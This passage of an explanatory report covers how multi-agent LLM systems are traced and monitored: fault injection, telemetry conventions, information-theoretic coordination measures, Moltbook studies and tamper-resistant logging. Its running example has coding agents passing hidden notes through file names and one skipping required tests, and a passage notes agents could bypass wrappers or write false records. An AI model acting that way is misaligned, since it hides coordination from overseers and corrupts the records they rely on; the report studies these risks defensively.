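Records of ordinary runs show the order of events, but investigators often want to know what would have happened under different conditions. llmmas-otel, a tool from August 2026, lets developers deliberately disturb a group of agents and record the result in the same format as an ordinary run. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues designed it to wrap an existing system, so that developers don't have to rebuild their agents on a new framework (*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, 2026).

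The developer uses decorators or similar short pieces of code to mark the main boundaries in the system, such as the start of a run, each phase of work, each agent's turn, messages between agents, tool calls and model calls. When one agent sends a message, llmmas-otel can attach the trace identifier to it and read the identifier on receipt. The message span also stores the names of the sender and receiver, a preview of the text and a hash (a short code computed from the full text). Two messages with the same hash almost certainly had the same content, so an investigator can match them without keeping the full text.

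The tool can also inject faults at these boundaries. A rule might apply only to messages from the planner to the first coder during the planning phase. The tool can delay such a message, drop it or cut it short. It can also make a tool call time out, or return a malformed reply from the model. The affected span stays in its usual place in the trace and is labelled with the injected fault, which makes it easier to compare a disturbed run with a normal one.

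Seyedghorban and colleagues tested two systems on 30 programming tasks, running each task five times under each of three conditions. One condition had no fault, one delayed the first model call in the planning phase by one second, and one delayed the message from planner to coder by one second. They measured amplification, the extra running time divided by the injected delay. A value of 1 means a one-second delay made the whole run one second longer.

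| System | Delayed step | Mean amplification | Median amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration with two agents | Model call | 1.053 | 1.036 |
| Demonstration with two agents | Message | 1.295 | 1.390 |
| ChatDev, a team of software agents | Model call | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev, a team of software agents | Message | 59.2 | 6.6 |

A one-second delay appeared to make ChatDev's runs 48 or 59 seconds longer on average. Seyedghorban and colleagues conclude that a small local disturbance can cascade through many later exchanges and model calls. They may be right, because ChatDev's agents talk to each other at length and an early difference could lead to more rounds of discussion.

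But random variation could produce much of the same result. The demonstration makes two model calls in a fixed order, so a one-second delay between them should add only one second. The message delay added about 0.3 seconds more than that, probably because the model's reply time varies. ChatDev makes many more calls and its conversations vary in length, so chance differences between runs should be much larger. The gap between means and medians also suggests that a few very long runs had a large effect. Delaying a message did more harm than delaying a model call when measured by the mean, but less when measured by the median.

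Comparing one set of undisturbed runs with another would help settle this, because any "amplification" between them would be noise. Seyedghorban and colleagues don't report such a comparison. They also tested only delays, not dropped or shortened messages, which change what an agent reads. The tool doesn't yet compare runs or rank likely causes, so users have to read the traces themselves.

For the invoicing group, rerunning the second coder with neutral file names would be more useful than adding delays. llmmas-otel has no built-in fault that changes a folder listing in this way, but developers can add new actions at the existing boundaries, although someone would first have to suspect the listing.

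### What the OpenTelemetry conventions standardise

If the two coders come from different vendors, they may record token use under different names, and a report that totals only one of those names will miss the other coder's use. Semantic conventions are agreed names and meanings for the fields in a record. OpenTelemetry (2026) gives the example of a web request, whose record should look the same whichever library or programming language produced it.

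For several years agents had nothing similar. Groves says separate projects invented their own names for what they recorded in 2023 and early 2024, before a working group formed within OpenTelemetry. Moshkovich and Zeltyn still found no widely adopted conventions for tracing agents in 2025. Groves considers version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions, which he dates to the middle of that year, the first mature one.

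The conventions now cover most of what appears in the span tree. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) lists operations for creating and invoking agents, planning, running a workflow, executing tools and calling models, as well as for retrieval and memory. OpenTelemetry defines fields for an agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation it belongs to, and the tokens it uses. The conventions also cover tool calls over MCP, including a way to pass the trace identifier to the tool's server. Another field holds the score when somebody evaluates a reply, though OpenTelemetry doesn't do the evaluating.

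Communication between agents has had less attention. Before OpenTelemetry moved its conventions elsewhere, its published list of standard operations included one for invoking an agent but none for sending a message between two agents that are already running. llmmas-otel has its own span types for sending and receiving such messages.

Wang reports that OpenTelemetry moved the conventions into their own repository in June 2026, that they still had the status "Development", and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. Field names can therefore still change, and some already have. Greptime (2026), a database company, notes that version 1.37 replaced the field gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name. OpenTelemetry advises existing instrumentation to keep producing the old version by default and to offer the new one as an option, so a company with several agents could easily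 end up with both versions.

Such mismatches are easy to overlook because they don't cause errors. Groves warns that a wrong field name produces zeros on a dashboard, and that one layer that doesn't follow the conventions can break a whole agent trace. He found that Langfuse and OpenInference, two widely used tools, converted standard names into their own, and that Spring AI used the right names but stored every value as text, including token counts. His ranking of tools is personal and dates from May 2026, so some of these faults may have been fixed. His advice to inspect the raw records before trusting a claim of compatibility is still sound. In the invoicing case, an engineer should check that both coders' token counts appear and roughly match the bill.

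### What wrappers miss, and how they fail

A wrapper exists only in the memory of the program that installed it. When a coder runs a shell command, the operating system starts a new process without any wrappers, so a wrapper around the save function misses files saved by a coder's own script. The trace may still contain a span for the command, with its duration and perhaps its text.

A developer can reduce this gap by instrumenting the new process too and passing it the trace identifier in an environment variable, a setting that a process normally inherits from the one that started it. The list of posts beside OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) shows that OpenTelemetry was still asking for help to stabilise this method in 2026. The method also works only for programs that have recording code. A script that a coder has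 just written will have none unless the coder added it or the company's setup loads it automatically.

Unplanned channels are a harder problem, because developers wrap the interactions they expect. Nobody at the invoicing company would have marked a folder listing as a message between agents. Even if a wrapper recorded the listing under the correct agent and task, an investigator would still have to realise that a file name in it was a message, and recording more spans would not help with that.

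Wrappers also need upkeep. OpenTelemetry says that, for each framework, engineers have to find suitable points to attach to, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the output, and maintain it all as the framework changes. This takes so much time that OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of it, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code. If a new version of a framework sends its calls through a different function, a wrapper on the old function may stop producing records. Groves notes that each operation can appear twice if a framework starts to produce its own spans and the company keeps its old wrapper. The recorded token totals would then double, but the bill would not change.

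A program can also bypass its own wrappers, even by accident. If one part of the program saved a direct reference to a function before the wrapper replaced it, that part will keep calling the original, and the wrapper will not record those calls. Code that an agent runs inside the same process could also restore the original function or write false records. This would be harder for a coding agent that runs its code in a separate process, though it might still be able to edit a log file if it has write permission. If agents may be acting against their operator's wishes, a wrapper's records are weak evidence unless a record outside the agents' control confirms them.

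Failures of the recorder can also leave gaps. AgentTrace lets an agent keep running when logging fails, which is sensible for a business that needs its invoices to go out. If it can't send records to the central store, it saves them in a local file, so an investigator may find a missing span there.

### The probe effect

Recording takes time, and the delay can change the behaviour an engineer is trying to observe. Engineers call this the probe effect. It matters most when two parts of a system run at once and the outcome depends on which acts first.

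In the span tree, the first coder finishes saving its file about 20 seconds before the second lists the folder, so a few milliseconds of logging would make no difference. Suppose instead that the coders work in parallel. Without recording, the first coder's save finishes at 17.95 seconds and the second coder's listing starts at 18.00, so the second coder reads the note. If a wrapper delays the save by 100 milliseconds, the listing comes first and the second coder never reads the note. The engineer would then see the fault only when recording is off.

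The llmmas-otel experiment doesn't show how much ordinary logging disturbs agents, because its one-second delays were far longer than most log writes and its results don't separate the effect of the delay from chance. A wrapper could cause a delay of that size if it waited for a reply from a distant or overloaded log server before letting the agent continue. Sending records in the background, as AgentTrace does, avoids most of that delay. An engineer can also run the group with empty wrappers, which make the extra call but write nothing, to see how much of any slowdown comes from writing the records.

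### When logging changes what a language-model agent does

A language model's reply depends on the text it receives, its settings and some randomness, so a log that the model never reads can't affect the reply directly. If a wrapper copies a prompt to storage that no agent can open and passes the original on unchanged, the model should be just as likely to give any particular answer as before, apart from timing effects.

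This condition fails more easily than developers may expect. AgentTrace removes marked-off reasoning from a reply before returning it. Suppose the planner explains in its marked-off reasoning why the slow tests matter, and the framework normally forwards the whole reply to the coders. With AgentTrace installed, the coders would receive the plan without the explanation. If the framework already strips out the reasoning, the coders receive the same text either way.

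Log text can also leak into an agent's input. A wrapper that prints a line to the screen may add that line to the tool output that the model receives. A log saved in the coders' shared folder may also end up in their input, as with AgentSight's database. Asking the agents to write out their reasoning for the log, or telling them that they are being monitored, changes the prompt and may change their work.

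Recording can also change the agents' behaviour more slowly, when people or programs act on the records. Moshkovich and Zeltyn propose a system that detects a problem in the traces, finds the likely cause and then changes the agent's prompt automatically. That may improve the agents, but the recorder is then part of the system that produces their behaviour. An investigator studying a later run would need to know how the prompt had changed and when.

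A company can test for such effects by comparing runs with and without recording, but it needs more runs than it might expect. If the second coder skips the slow tests in 30% of runs with or without recording, 20 runs will contain six skips on average, with a standard deviation of about two. Four skips in 20 runs with recording and eight in 20 without would therefore be unremarkable. The engineer can first do a quicker check by feeding in the same earlier replies in both setups and comparing the exact text sent to the model. If the texts match, the engineer can stop checking the prompt and test the timing.

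## The view that the group should be measured as a whole

Suppose the invoicing company has complete transcripts from both coders, and every save and folder listing carries the right name and time. An engineer could still read each transcript in full and find nothing wrong, because the fault lies in how the coders' choices combine. Supporters of measuring the group as a whole start from cases like this. They would turn each agent's behaviour into a series of numbers and calculate how strongly the series depend on one another. This often requires only a record of what each agent chose and when, which even a poor log may contain.

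### Two coins and an exclusive-or

In a simplified version of the invoicing case, each coder writes half of a data export and picks a date format, day first (0) or month first (1), at random with equal probability. The export fails when the formats differ. This rule is called exclusive-or, and its result is 1 (here, failure) when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

| First coder | Second coder | Export fails | Probability |
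|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

An engineer who has only the first coder's record and the list of failures learns nothing from comparing them, because half of the exports fail whether that coder writes the day first or the month first. The second coder's record is equally useless by itself, but with both records the engineer can predict every failure.

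Information theory puts numbers on this. The entropy of an outcome Y measures how uncertain it is:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

For a fair coin this comes to 1 bit. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The export fails half the time, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Knowing one coder's choice leaves the full bit of uncertainty, and knowing both leaves none:

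I(X₁;Y) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

I(X₂;Y) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

A more detailed transcript of either coder's choices would not change the two zeros. But the calculation requires both coders' records and the outcome, matched export by export, so it doesn't replace good recording.

The coders in this example also never influence each other. Each tosses its own coin, and the export program combines the results. The engineer has found a fault that appears only in the combined results, but has no evidence that the coders coordinated.

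### Redundancy and synergy

*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) proposes a way to split up the information that several sources carry about an outcome. With two sources, there are four parts: redundancy, which either source provides by itself; the unique information of each source, which the other lacks; and synergy, which only the two together provide.

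I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

I(X₁;Y) = redundancy + unique₁

I(X₂;Y) = redundancy + unique₂

These three equations have four unknowns, so one of the parts needs a separate definition. A common choice is to define redundancy as the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). The table applies this definition to exclusive-or and two other simple rules. Unique information is zero in all three.

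| Rule | One source alone | Both sources | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: both coders always choose alike, and the outcome follows their choice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or: the outcome is 1 if the choices differ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| And: the outcome is 1 only if both choices are 1 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.500 |

The amount of synergy depends on how it is defined. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, apply another definition to the "and" rule. This definition counts only what somebody could disclose about the outcome without revealing anything about either source, and it gives a synergy of 0.311 bits instead of 0.5. They say that no definition is best for every purpose, so anyone who reports an amount of synergy also has to state the definition used.

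An older measure, interaction information, gives a single number, which for two sources equals synergy minus redundancy (*Multivariate information measures*, 2011). A value of zero could therefore mean that the agents' records contain neither, or equal amounts of both.

Riedl and Rosas propose that a group's behaviour is emergent only if the group carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to its task. This definition is narrower than the one used for the invoicing group. If the second coder copies the first coder's habit of skipping tests, their records overlap more. That overlap counts as redundancy, so a search for synergy alone could miss the habit.

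### Riedl's guessing game

Riedl tested for synergy in groups of language-model agents playing a number game. Ten agents each propose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents are told only whether the sum was too high or too low. They can't see one another's guesses or how many others are playing.

Ten identical agents would usually get stuck. If the target is 137 and they all guess 13, the sum is 130, which is too low. If they all move to 14, the sum is 140, which is too high. To reach 137, they have to start acting differently from each other without talking. For example, three agents could guess 13 while the other seven guess 14.

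Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt added a description of an invented person, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the personas and told the agents to "carefully think through step-by-step what others might guess" and adjust their own guesses to complement the group. Riedl calls this the theory-of-mind prompt, after the psychological term for reasoning about what others think.

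To compare agents, Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess and classified each result as low or high. For each of the 45 possible pairs of agents, the first measure calculates synergy, the information about the pair's next guesses that their present guesses provide only in combination. The group's score is the median over all pairs.

The second measure uses the group's error V, the difference between the sum and the target:

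S = I(Vₜ;Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ;Vₜ₊₁)

The first term measures how well the present error predicts the next one. The sum adds up how well each of the ten agents' guesses predicts that next error. A positive S suggests that the whole predicts something the separate parts do not. But the formula counts redundant information more than once. If all ten agents carry the same 0.1 bits about the next error, it subtracts 1 bit instead of 0.1, so S can be negative even when there is synergy.

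A third measure calculates how much three agents together reveal about the next group error, and how much more that is than the best pair among them reveals.

### The shuffled baselines and the results

Short records produce some apparent information by chance, so Riedl compared the real games with altered copies. One alteration swaps the guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the sums the same but removes any stable roles. Another shifts each agent's series in time separately, which preserves that agent's own rhythm but breaks its alignment with the others. A third moves blocks of rounds for all the agents at once. The guesses stay aligned within each block, so this mainly tests whether the past predicts the future. Riedl also simulated naive agents that follow the midpoint rule mechanically, and removed their predicted behaviour from the real records.

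Pair synergy was significant in about 32% of the individual groups and the second measure in only about 3.5%, where chance would give about 5%. Tests that pooled all the groups were still strongly positive on both measures. So the second measure provides evidence about hundreds of groups taken together, but it could rarely show anything about a single group, which is all a company has when it wants to diagnose its own four agents.

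The three-agent measure differed most clearly between prompts. The agents' guesses jointly predicted the next group error under the theory-of-mind prompt (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴), but not under the other two. Pairs of agents accounted for nearly all of this predictive power, so measuring three together added little.

The choice of baseline had a large effect on the pair measure's p-values when Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two. A small p-value means that chance alone would seldom produce so much apparent synergy.

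| Prompt | After removing steady trends over time | After removing the naive agents' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Persona | 0.0000032 | 0.896 |
| Theory of mind | 0.991 | 0.025 |

The two baselines lead to opposite conclusions about which groups had synergy. Riedl prefers the naive-agent baseline because it removes the effect of agents merely following the same feedback, and attributes the theory-of-mind groups' result under the other baseline to sparse data. This argument is reasonable, but the remaining evidence for those groups in this test is modest (p = 0.025).

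The prompts made no significant difference to how often GPT-4.1 groups won. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, though groups with more of both did better. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, won at most 14% of its games, while the others won between 51% and 75%. Most showed some signs of synergy, but which tests they passed varied by model and prompt. The experiment is fairly good evidence that a prompt can change how agents' choices depend on one another. But it covers only one game, which was designed to reward complementary guesses, so it is weak evidence of how often synergy would appear in ordinary office work.

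### Emergence in simulated crowds

Researchers were trying to detect emergence in simulations well before agents ran on language models. *EB-DEVS* (2020), which describes a framework for such simulations, sorts the detection methods into three classes. Variable-based methods track a quantity such as entropy. Event-based methods define an emergent event as a complex event that breaks down into a sequence of simple ones, and one researcher used this definition to analyse finished simulations. Grammar-based methods describe behaviour with formal rules, and later versions can handle several types of agents and agents that join or leave.

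Some methods need only the agents' movements. *Singular knee identification to support emergence recognition* (2024) puts the paths of all the agents into one table and calculates its singular values, which indicate how many independent patterns the table contains. A flock can be described with far fewer patterns than birds that fly independently. Of eight candidate measures, the best was the angle of the bend in the curve of singular values. The tests included simulations and a video of 18 flocking birds. *Quantifying Emergent Behaviors in Agent-Based Models using Mean Information Gain* (2025) measures how much uncertainty about other elements remains when certain properties are known, and uses this to distinguish ordered from disordered movement in simulated walkers.

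These researchers could start from positions, which are already numbers. An engineer studying the coders has to decide which numbers to use, and would learn no more about the notes from a count of saved files than from the token bill.

### Graphs built from messages and shared files

An interaction graph is a more natural place to start for agents that write to each other. Each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from the sender of a message to the agent that received it. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses such a graph to find malicious agents. It trains a scoring method on graphs from attack-free runs, then scores each agent by its replies and connections and cuts off those with high scores. *SentinelAgent* (2025) adds tools as points and reports finding collusion between agents in case studies.

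Shared files need an extra step. An engineer can add each file as a point, draw arrows to it from the agent that wrote it and from it to each agent that later read it, and then link the writer directly to each reader. Counting every folder listing as a read would again connect almost every agent, so for the coders' notes the engineer might keep only the arrows to agents that later reuse an unusual word from the file's name.

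Three kinds of change in the graph can suggest coordination.

A new hub is an agent that suddenly has many more connections than before. The planner is a hub by design, so its many arrows are expected. If most arrows began to point away from the first coder, that would be worth investigating.

An agent's clustering is the share of possible links among its contacts that actually exist. If the planner deals separately with both coders and the reviewer, and those three have no contact with each other, the planner's clustering is 0. Once the coders start exchanging notes, one of the three possible links exists and the planner's clustering rises to 1/3. In a large population, a sudden rise in clustering can reveal groups that nobody set up.

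The third change is converging vocabulary. Suppose the coders' file names contain 40 different words in the first week, and both coders use 4 of them. A week later the names contain 50 different words, and both coders use 15 of them. The shared proportion has risen from 10% to 30%. The coders may have developed a convention, or the planner may have started using those words in the tasks it gives them.

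Simple counts can mislead even in simulations where the experimenter knows whether a pattern has emerged. *A Hierarchical Framework with Spatio-Temporal Consistency Learning for Emergence Detection* (2024) found that the number of links between simulated birds or pedestrians fluctuated even when no emergent pattern was present. In simulated traffic, the number changed only slightly when a pattern formed or dissolved. An earlier detector that relied on each agent's number of links also performed poorly. An alert based only on the number of links would probably produce false alarms.

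### Moltbook, observed through its posts

Moltbook, a public discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. As on Reddit, agents post in topic-based communities, comment and vote. Outside researchers can collect what the agents publish, but usually can't see their prompts, models or owners' instructions. Moltbook is therefore a large real example of a group that outsiders can observe only through its outputs.

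*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) draws on about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 185,000 active agents on Moltbook, collected over eight months. Many group patterns resembled those on human sites. A few posts attracted enormous discussions while most attracted little, and the rate of new comments fell roughly in proportion to a post's age. But a post with twice as many comments has only about 1.7 times as many upvotes on Moltbook, compared with about twice as many on Reddit.

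Such similarities are weak evidence of what the individual agents are doing. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared language-model agents with humans in repeated cooperation games. Cooperation among the chosen model's agents fell early and then levelled off, as it did in the human groups, but the individual agents did not behave like the individual humans.

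Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for lasting hubs in Moltbook's early weeks and tested whether posts were converging in vocabulary and meaning. The network was very active, but their measures showed no lasting hubs and no continuing convergence. To find hubs, they drew a graph for each day, with an arrow from each commenter to the agent it answered. No day had more than nine dominant hubs, and different agents held those positions on different days. Posts became more similar to their closest neighbours in meaning during the first three days, then stayed at that level. New phrases kept replacing old ones at a steady rate.

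Li and colleagues then tested for influence directly. For each comment, they measured whether the agent's next 20 posts were closer in meaning to the post it had commented on than its previous 20 were. They repeated this with random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on, so that a shared news topic would affect both comparisons. The average change was about zero in both. A similar test found that agents didn't move towards the subjects of their own most popular posts. Li and colleagues call this "interaction without influence".

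The baseline makes this study more convincing than a graph alone would be. But averages over 20 posts could hide a narrow habit, such as a trick for naming files that an agent picks up once and seldom uses. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month, reached a different conclusion. It reports that agents respond strongly to social rewards and converge on the norms of their communities. The findings could both be true if agents adopt a community's style without changing what they write about, but neither study shows whether they do.

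Posts alone also don't show who runs the accounts. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account with 6,384 posts in 15 days, about one every three and a half minutes. Such an account can look like a leader in a graph just because somebody automated it. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) adds that Moltbook doesn't record whether users wrote or edited their agents' posts, so some apparent agent behaviour may be human.

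### Copies that agree without interacting

The most serious objection to these measures is that agents can behave alike without affecting one another. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) points out that many agents share a design or a model, or use models trained on overlapping data. If two such agents receive similar prompts, we should expect them to behave similarly.

Experiments support this. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compared language models that just picked an option with models that tried to pick the same option as a partner. Human pairs agreed 14% of the time when just picking and 31% when trying to match. Pairs of different language models agreed considerably more often than human pairs when just picking, and 53% of the time when trying to match. So a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of coordination, even between agents that use different models.

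The same problem affects Moltbook. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) says shared models, similar prompts or the site's own recommendations might have contributed to the patterns it found. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) examined the software that most Moltbook agents run on and concluded that the text in an agent's context, including its identity file and instructions, largely shapes what it writes.

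Riedl and Rosas partly answer this by arguing that perfect copies can contribute only redundancy, so synergy is evidence against mere copying. But the two coin-tossing coders had a full bit of synergy without interacting, and the harmful habit in the invoicing case is a form of copying. An engineer needs to know how much the same agents would agree if they had no contact.

Suppose half of the planner's requests are urgent. Each coder skips the slow tests on 90% of urgent tasks and 10% of ordinary ones, regardless of what the other coder does. The two coders make the same choice on 82% of tasks. The mutual information between their choices is about 0.32 bits, all of it due to the urgency of the requests. If the engineer looks at urgent and ordinary tasks separately, the mutual information falls to zero.

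| Baseline | What it preserves | What the non-interacting coders would show |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the second coder's choices across all tasks | How often each coder skips the tests | A false sign of coordination, about 0.32 bits above the baseline |
| Swap the two coders' names at random within each task | The combined choices on each task | Nothing about influence, because this tests only for stable roles |
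| Shuffle the second coder's choices among urgent tasks and among ordinary tasks separately | The effect of urgency on both coders | No excess over the baseline |
| Run the same coders on the same requests with separate file stores | The models, the prompts and the requests | No excess over the baseline |

Only the last two baselines separate shared causes from interaction. Matched shuffling works on old records, but the engineer has to know and record what the agents had in common. If the provider updated the model on a certain day, the engineer would also have to match tasks by date. Matched shuffling can also miss real influence. If the second coder reads one note and skips the slow tests from then on, its choices no longer vary with the first coder's, so shuffling them does not change the result.

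Separate file stores would catch that case, because a second coder that never saw the note would keep running the tests. The comparison needs many runs, since agents' behaviour varies by chance. The company also needs access to the same models and prompts, so nobody could make this comparison for Moltbook from its posts alone.

### How much data the measures need

Estimates of mutual information from small samples are usually too high. With few observations, some combinations happen to occur together and others never occur at all, which looks like a relationship. A standard estimate of the average excess, in bits, is

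(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2)

Here a and b are the numbers of possible values on the two sides, and N is the number of independent observations. The table shows roughly how many observations are needed to reduce the excess to 0.01 bits.

| What the engineer compares | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| One agent's two-way choice with a two-way outcome | 70 |
| Two agents' two-way choices with the same agents' next choices | 650 |
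| The same, with three possible choices each | 4,600 |
| Ten agents' two-way choices, taken together, with a two-way outcome | 74,000 |

These figures are guides, not strict minimums. Riedl used corrected estimates and subtracted the values from shuffled records, which should remove much of the average excess, but random error remains. Successive choices by one agent are also seldom fully independent, so real records contain less evidence than their length suggests. If each coder finishes 20 tasks a day, 650 tasks take more than a month, but the habit of leaving notes took hold within a week.

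Measuring only pairs requires less data but can miss patterns that involve more agents. Suppose three agents each toss a fair coin, and the outcome depends on whether the number of heads is odd or even. Any two coins carry 0 bits of information about the outcome, while all three carry 1 bit. Calculating every part of the decomposition instead is impractical for large groups. Three sources already produce 18 parts, and Riedl and Rosas regard the calculation as intractable for six or more.

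They advise researchers to run their whole calculation first on invented data with known answers, including the copy and exclusive-or rules. The engineer at the invoicing company could generate as many exclusive-or tasks as the real log contains, add a realistic amount of random error, and check how often the calculation detects the synergy. If it usually misses the synergy there, a result of zero on the real log is not evidence that the coders are acting independently.

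## The view that recording must be designed in before deployment

The calculations in the last section only work on records that somebody kept at the time. If nobody saved the second coder's date formats, better statistics can't recover them. Supporters of designed-in recording therefore want a recorder running before the agents start work, and care less about whether it sits inside or outside the agents' software.

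### What can only be guessed afterwards

Suppose the invoicing company installs AgentSight the morning after its customers complain. AgentSight would record the next note between the coders, but not the week in which they developed the habit. The company couldn't ask the second coder why it skipped the slow tests, because the session in which it made that choice would have ended. A new session of the same model would have only the text the company gave it, and would probably produce a plausible explanation that nobody could check. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) contrasts this with a human engineer, whom colleagues can question about a change afterwards.

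Software can fill such gaps only by inference. Wang and colleagues describe Watson, a tool that reconstructs an agent's possible reasoning from its inputs and outputs. The reconstruction may be right, but the agent never wrote it. For the second coder, "followed the note in the folder" and "thought the slow tests were unnecessary" could both fit the same record.

An investigator may need the random draws that partly determine a language model's words, but even a full transcript omits them. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows that when an investigator changes one step and reruns the rest, fresh random draws in the later steps can make a step that did nothing look as influential as the decisive one. Reusing the original draws removes that confusion, though it can still miss a step that did matter. Nobody can recover the exact draws from the finished text, so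 Mahale wants developers to record them. He demonstrated the problem on a small artificial chain of steps, not on real agents.

Agents should also be easier to record than people. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design them to record their activities automatically and in detail.

### What current logging methods leave out

Wang and colleagues' survey gives some idea of what developers of logging methods have chosen to record. It covers 90 core studies, selected by filtering 117 candidate papers and adding some recent ones. In a comparison table, they score 16 logging methods, including AgentSight, AgentTrace and llmmas-otel, with a yes or no on ten criteria. Three criteria concern where a method records, five what it records, and two whether it works from inside or outside the agents' software.

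| Type of evidence | How consistently the methods record it |
|---|---|
| Single calls to models and tools | Widely |
| Inputs, results, times and the surrounding context | Commonly |
| Exchanges between agents or components | Less consistently |
| The agent's stated reasoning | In a smaller set of methods |
| The permissions behind an action | In a smaller set of methods |
| Rich inside context together with outside events | In only a few methods |

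Wang and colleagues attribute the weak rows to the extra work involved. A method that records an exchange has to preserve who took part, how they were related and what happened at each end. It can copy inputs and results as the agent runs, but developers have to arrange for the agent to expose its reasoning and for each action to carry the permission behind it. They cite two methods that combine evidence from inside and outside the agent. One intercepts sensitive tool calls before they run, and the other adds outside protocol and system events to a step-by-step record of the agent's intentions and plans.

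The table covers research methods, so it is weak evidence about commercial products. A "yes" also doesn't show how completely a method records something. The survey defines communication narrowly, so a method qualifies if it records messages, handoffs or protocol exchanges, but not if it records only local tool calls. The coders' notes consist of a file save and a folder listing. Both are tool calls, so a method could meet all ten criteria and still not treat the notes as communication.

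### Identifiers and activity logs

The case for designing in these records goes back at least to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. It assesses three measures (agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs) and calls for more research before anyone makes them compulsory.

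An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's outputs. It could be a short header on a request to an online service or a watermark on an image. The designer has to decide which outputs carry the label, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. Only a label that identifies a particular agent would have helped with the file store's log, where all four agents shared a login.

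Chan and colleagues would also let the identifier link to an "agent card" listing details such as the agent's goals, tools and permissions, and whether a person or another agent started it. The last detail matters because agents can create sub-agents, and Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no method for determining when one had been created. Recording the creation in the parent agent's software as it happens would avoid having to infer it later.

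Chan and colleagues want both the company that runs an agent and the providers of its tools to keep activity logs. The company's logs may be better for seeing how a tool affects the agent's overall behaviour, and the tool providers' logs for seeing the effects of the tool itself. Investigators could combine logs from several agents to look for unwanted communication between them. Harm may appear long after an agent has finished, so Chan and colleagues expect companies will have to keep some logs well beyond the agent's lifetime.

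Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, extend this to shared systems outside the agents, which they compare to traffic lights and speed cameras. One proposal, identity binding, ties an agent or its actions to a legally responsible person or company, as a number plate ties a car to its owner. The link need not be public. Other proposals would make it possible for third parties to certify claims about an agent, for people to report incidents, or for an agent's actions to be reversed.

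The proposals differ in how much they depend on others adopting them. An agent's ID is useful only if the services it deals with recognise it, but a company can benefit from a way to supervise or undo its agents' actions even if nobody else has one. The invoicing company controls the file store, so it can introduce separate logins without waiting for a worldwide standard.

### Delegation, permissions and protected storage

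A record of who acted does not show whether the agent was allowed to act. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the record needed when several agents work together as a single trace showing who authorised an action, on what basis and for what purpose. Most audit systems were built around one application and one transaction, so somebody has to assemble this trace from the logs of different agents and organisations, which use different clocks.

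For the invoicing group, the planner's handoff could include a rule that the second coder must run all the tests. The full set takes four minutes. The span tree showed a test run of nine seconds but contained nothing to compare it with. With the rule in the same record, a simple check would find that the coder had skipped required tests without permission. The check wouldn't reveal the notes, but it could stop the rounding error from reaching customers, and it would give an investigator a reason to look at what the coder had read beforehand. This is probably the best argument for recording permissions, because the check can catch the harm even if nobody guessed how the agents would cause it.

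The records also need to be stored where the agents can't change them. Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose a design for coding agents. A program attached to the agent's software, or to the path of its model and tool calls, logs each session and sends the log to a registry the agent can't reach. When somebody commits a change to the code, the program signs a statement listing the sessions that contributed to it, with a hash of each session's log. Editing the statement later invalidates the signature, and an edited log no longer matches its hash. A release gate can then block code whose statement is missing or invalid.

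Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a signature doesn't prevent deletion or prove that the statement is complete or true. They describe the system's components but report no results from running it.

Their format can also miss how one agent in a group influences another. For a code change, it treats only the sessions that edited the committed code as relevant. Suppose the first coder leaves its note on Monday while working on something else, and the second coder reads it on Thursday and commits untested code. The signed statement would omit Monday's session because it didn't edit the committed code. The field that links a session to the one that started it is optional, so the statement could also omit the planner's role.

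### What the EU AI Act requires

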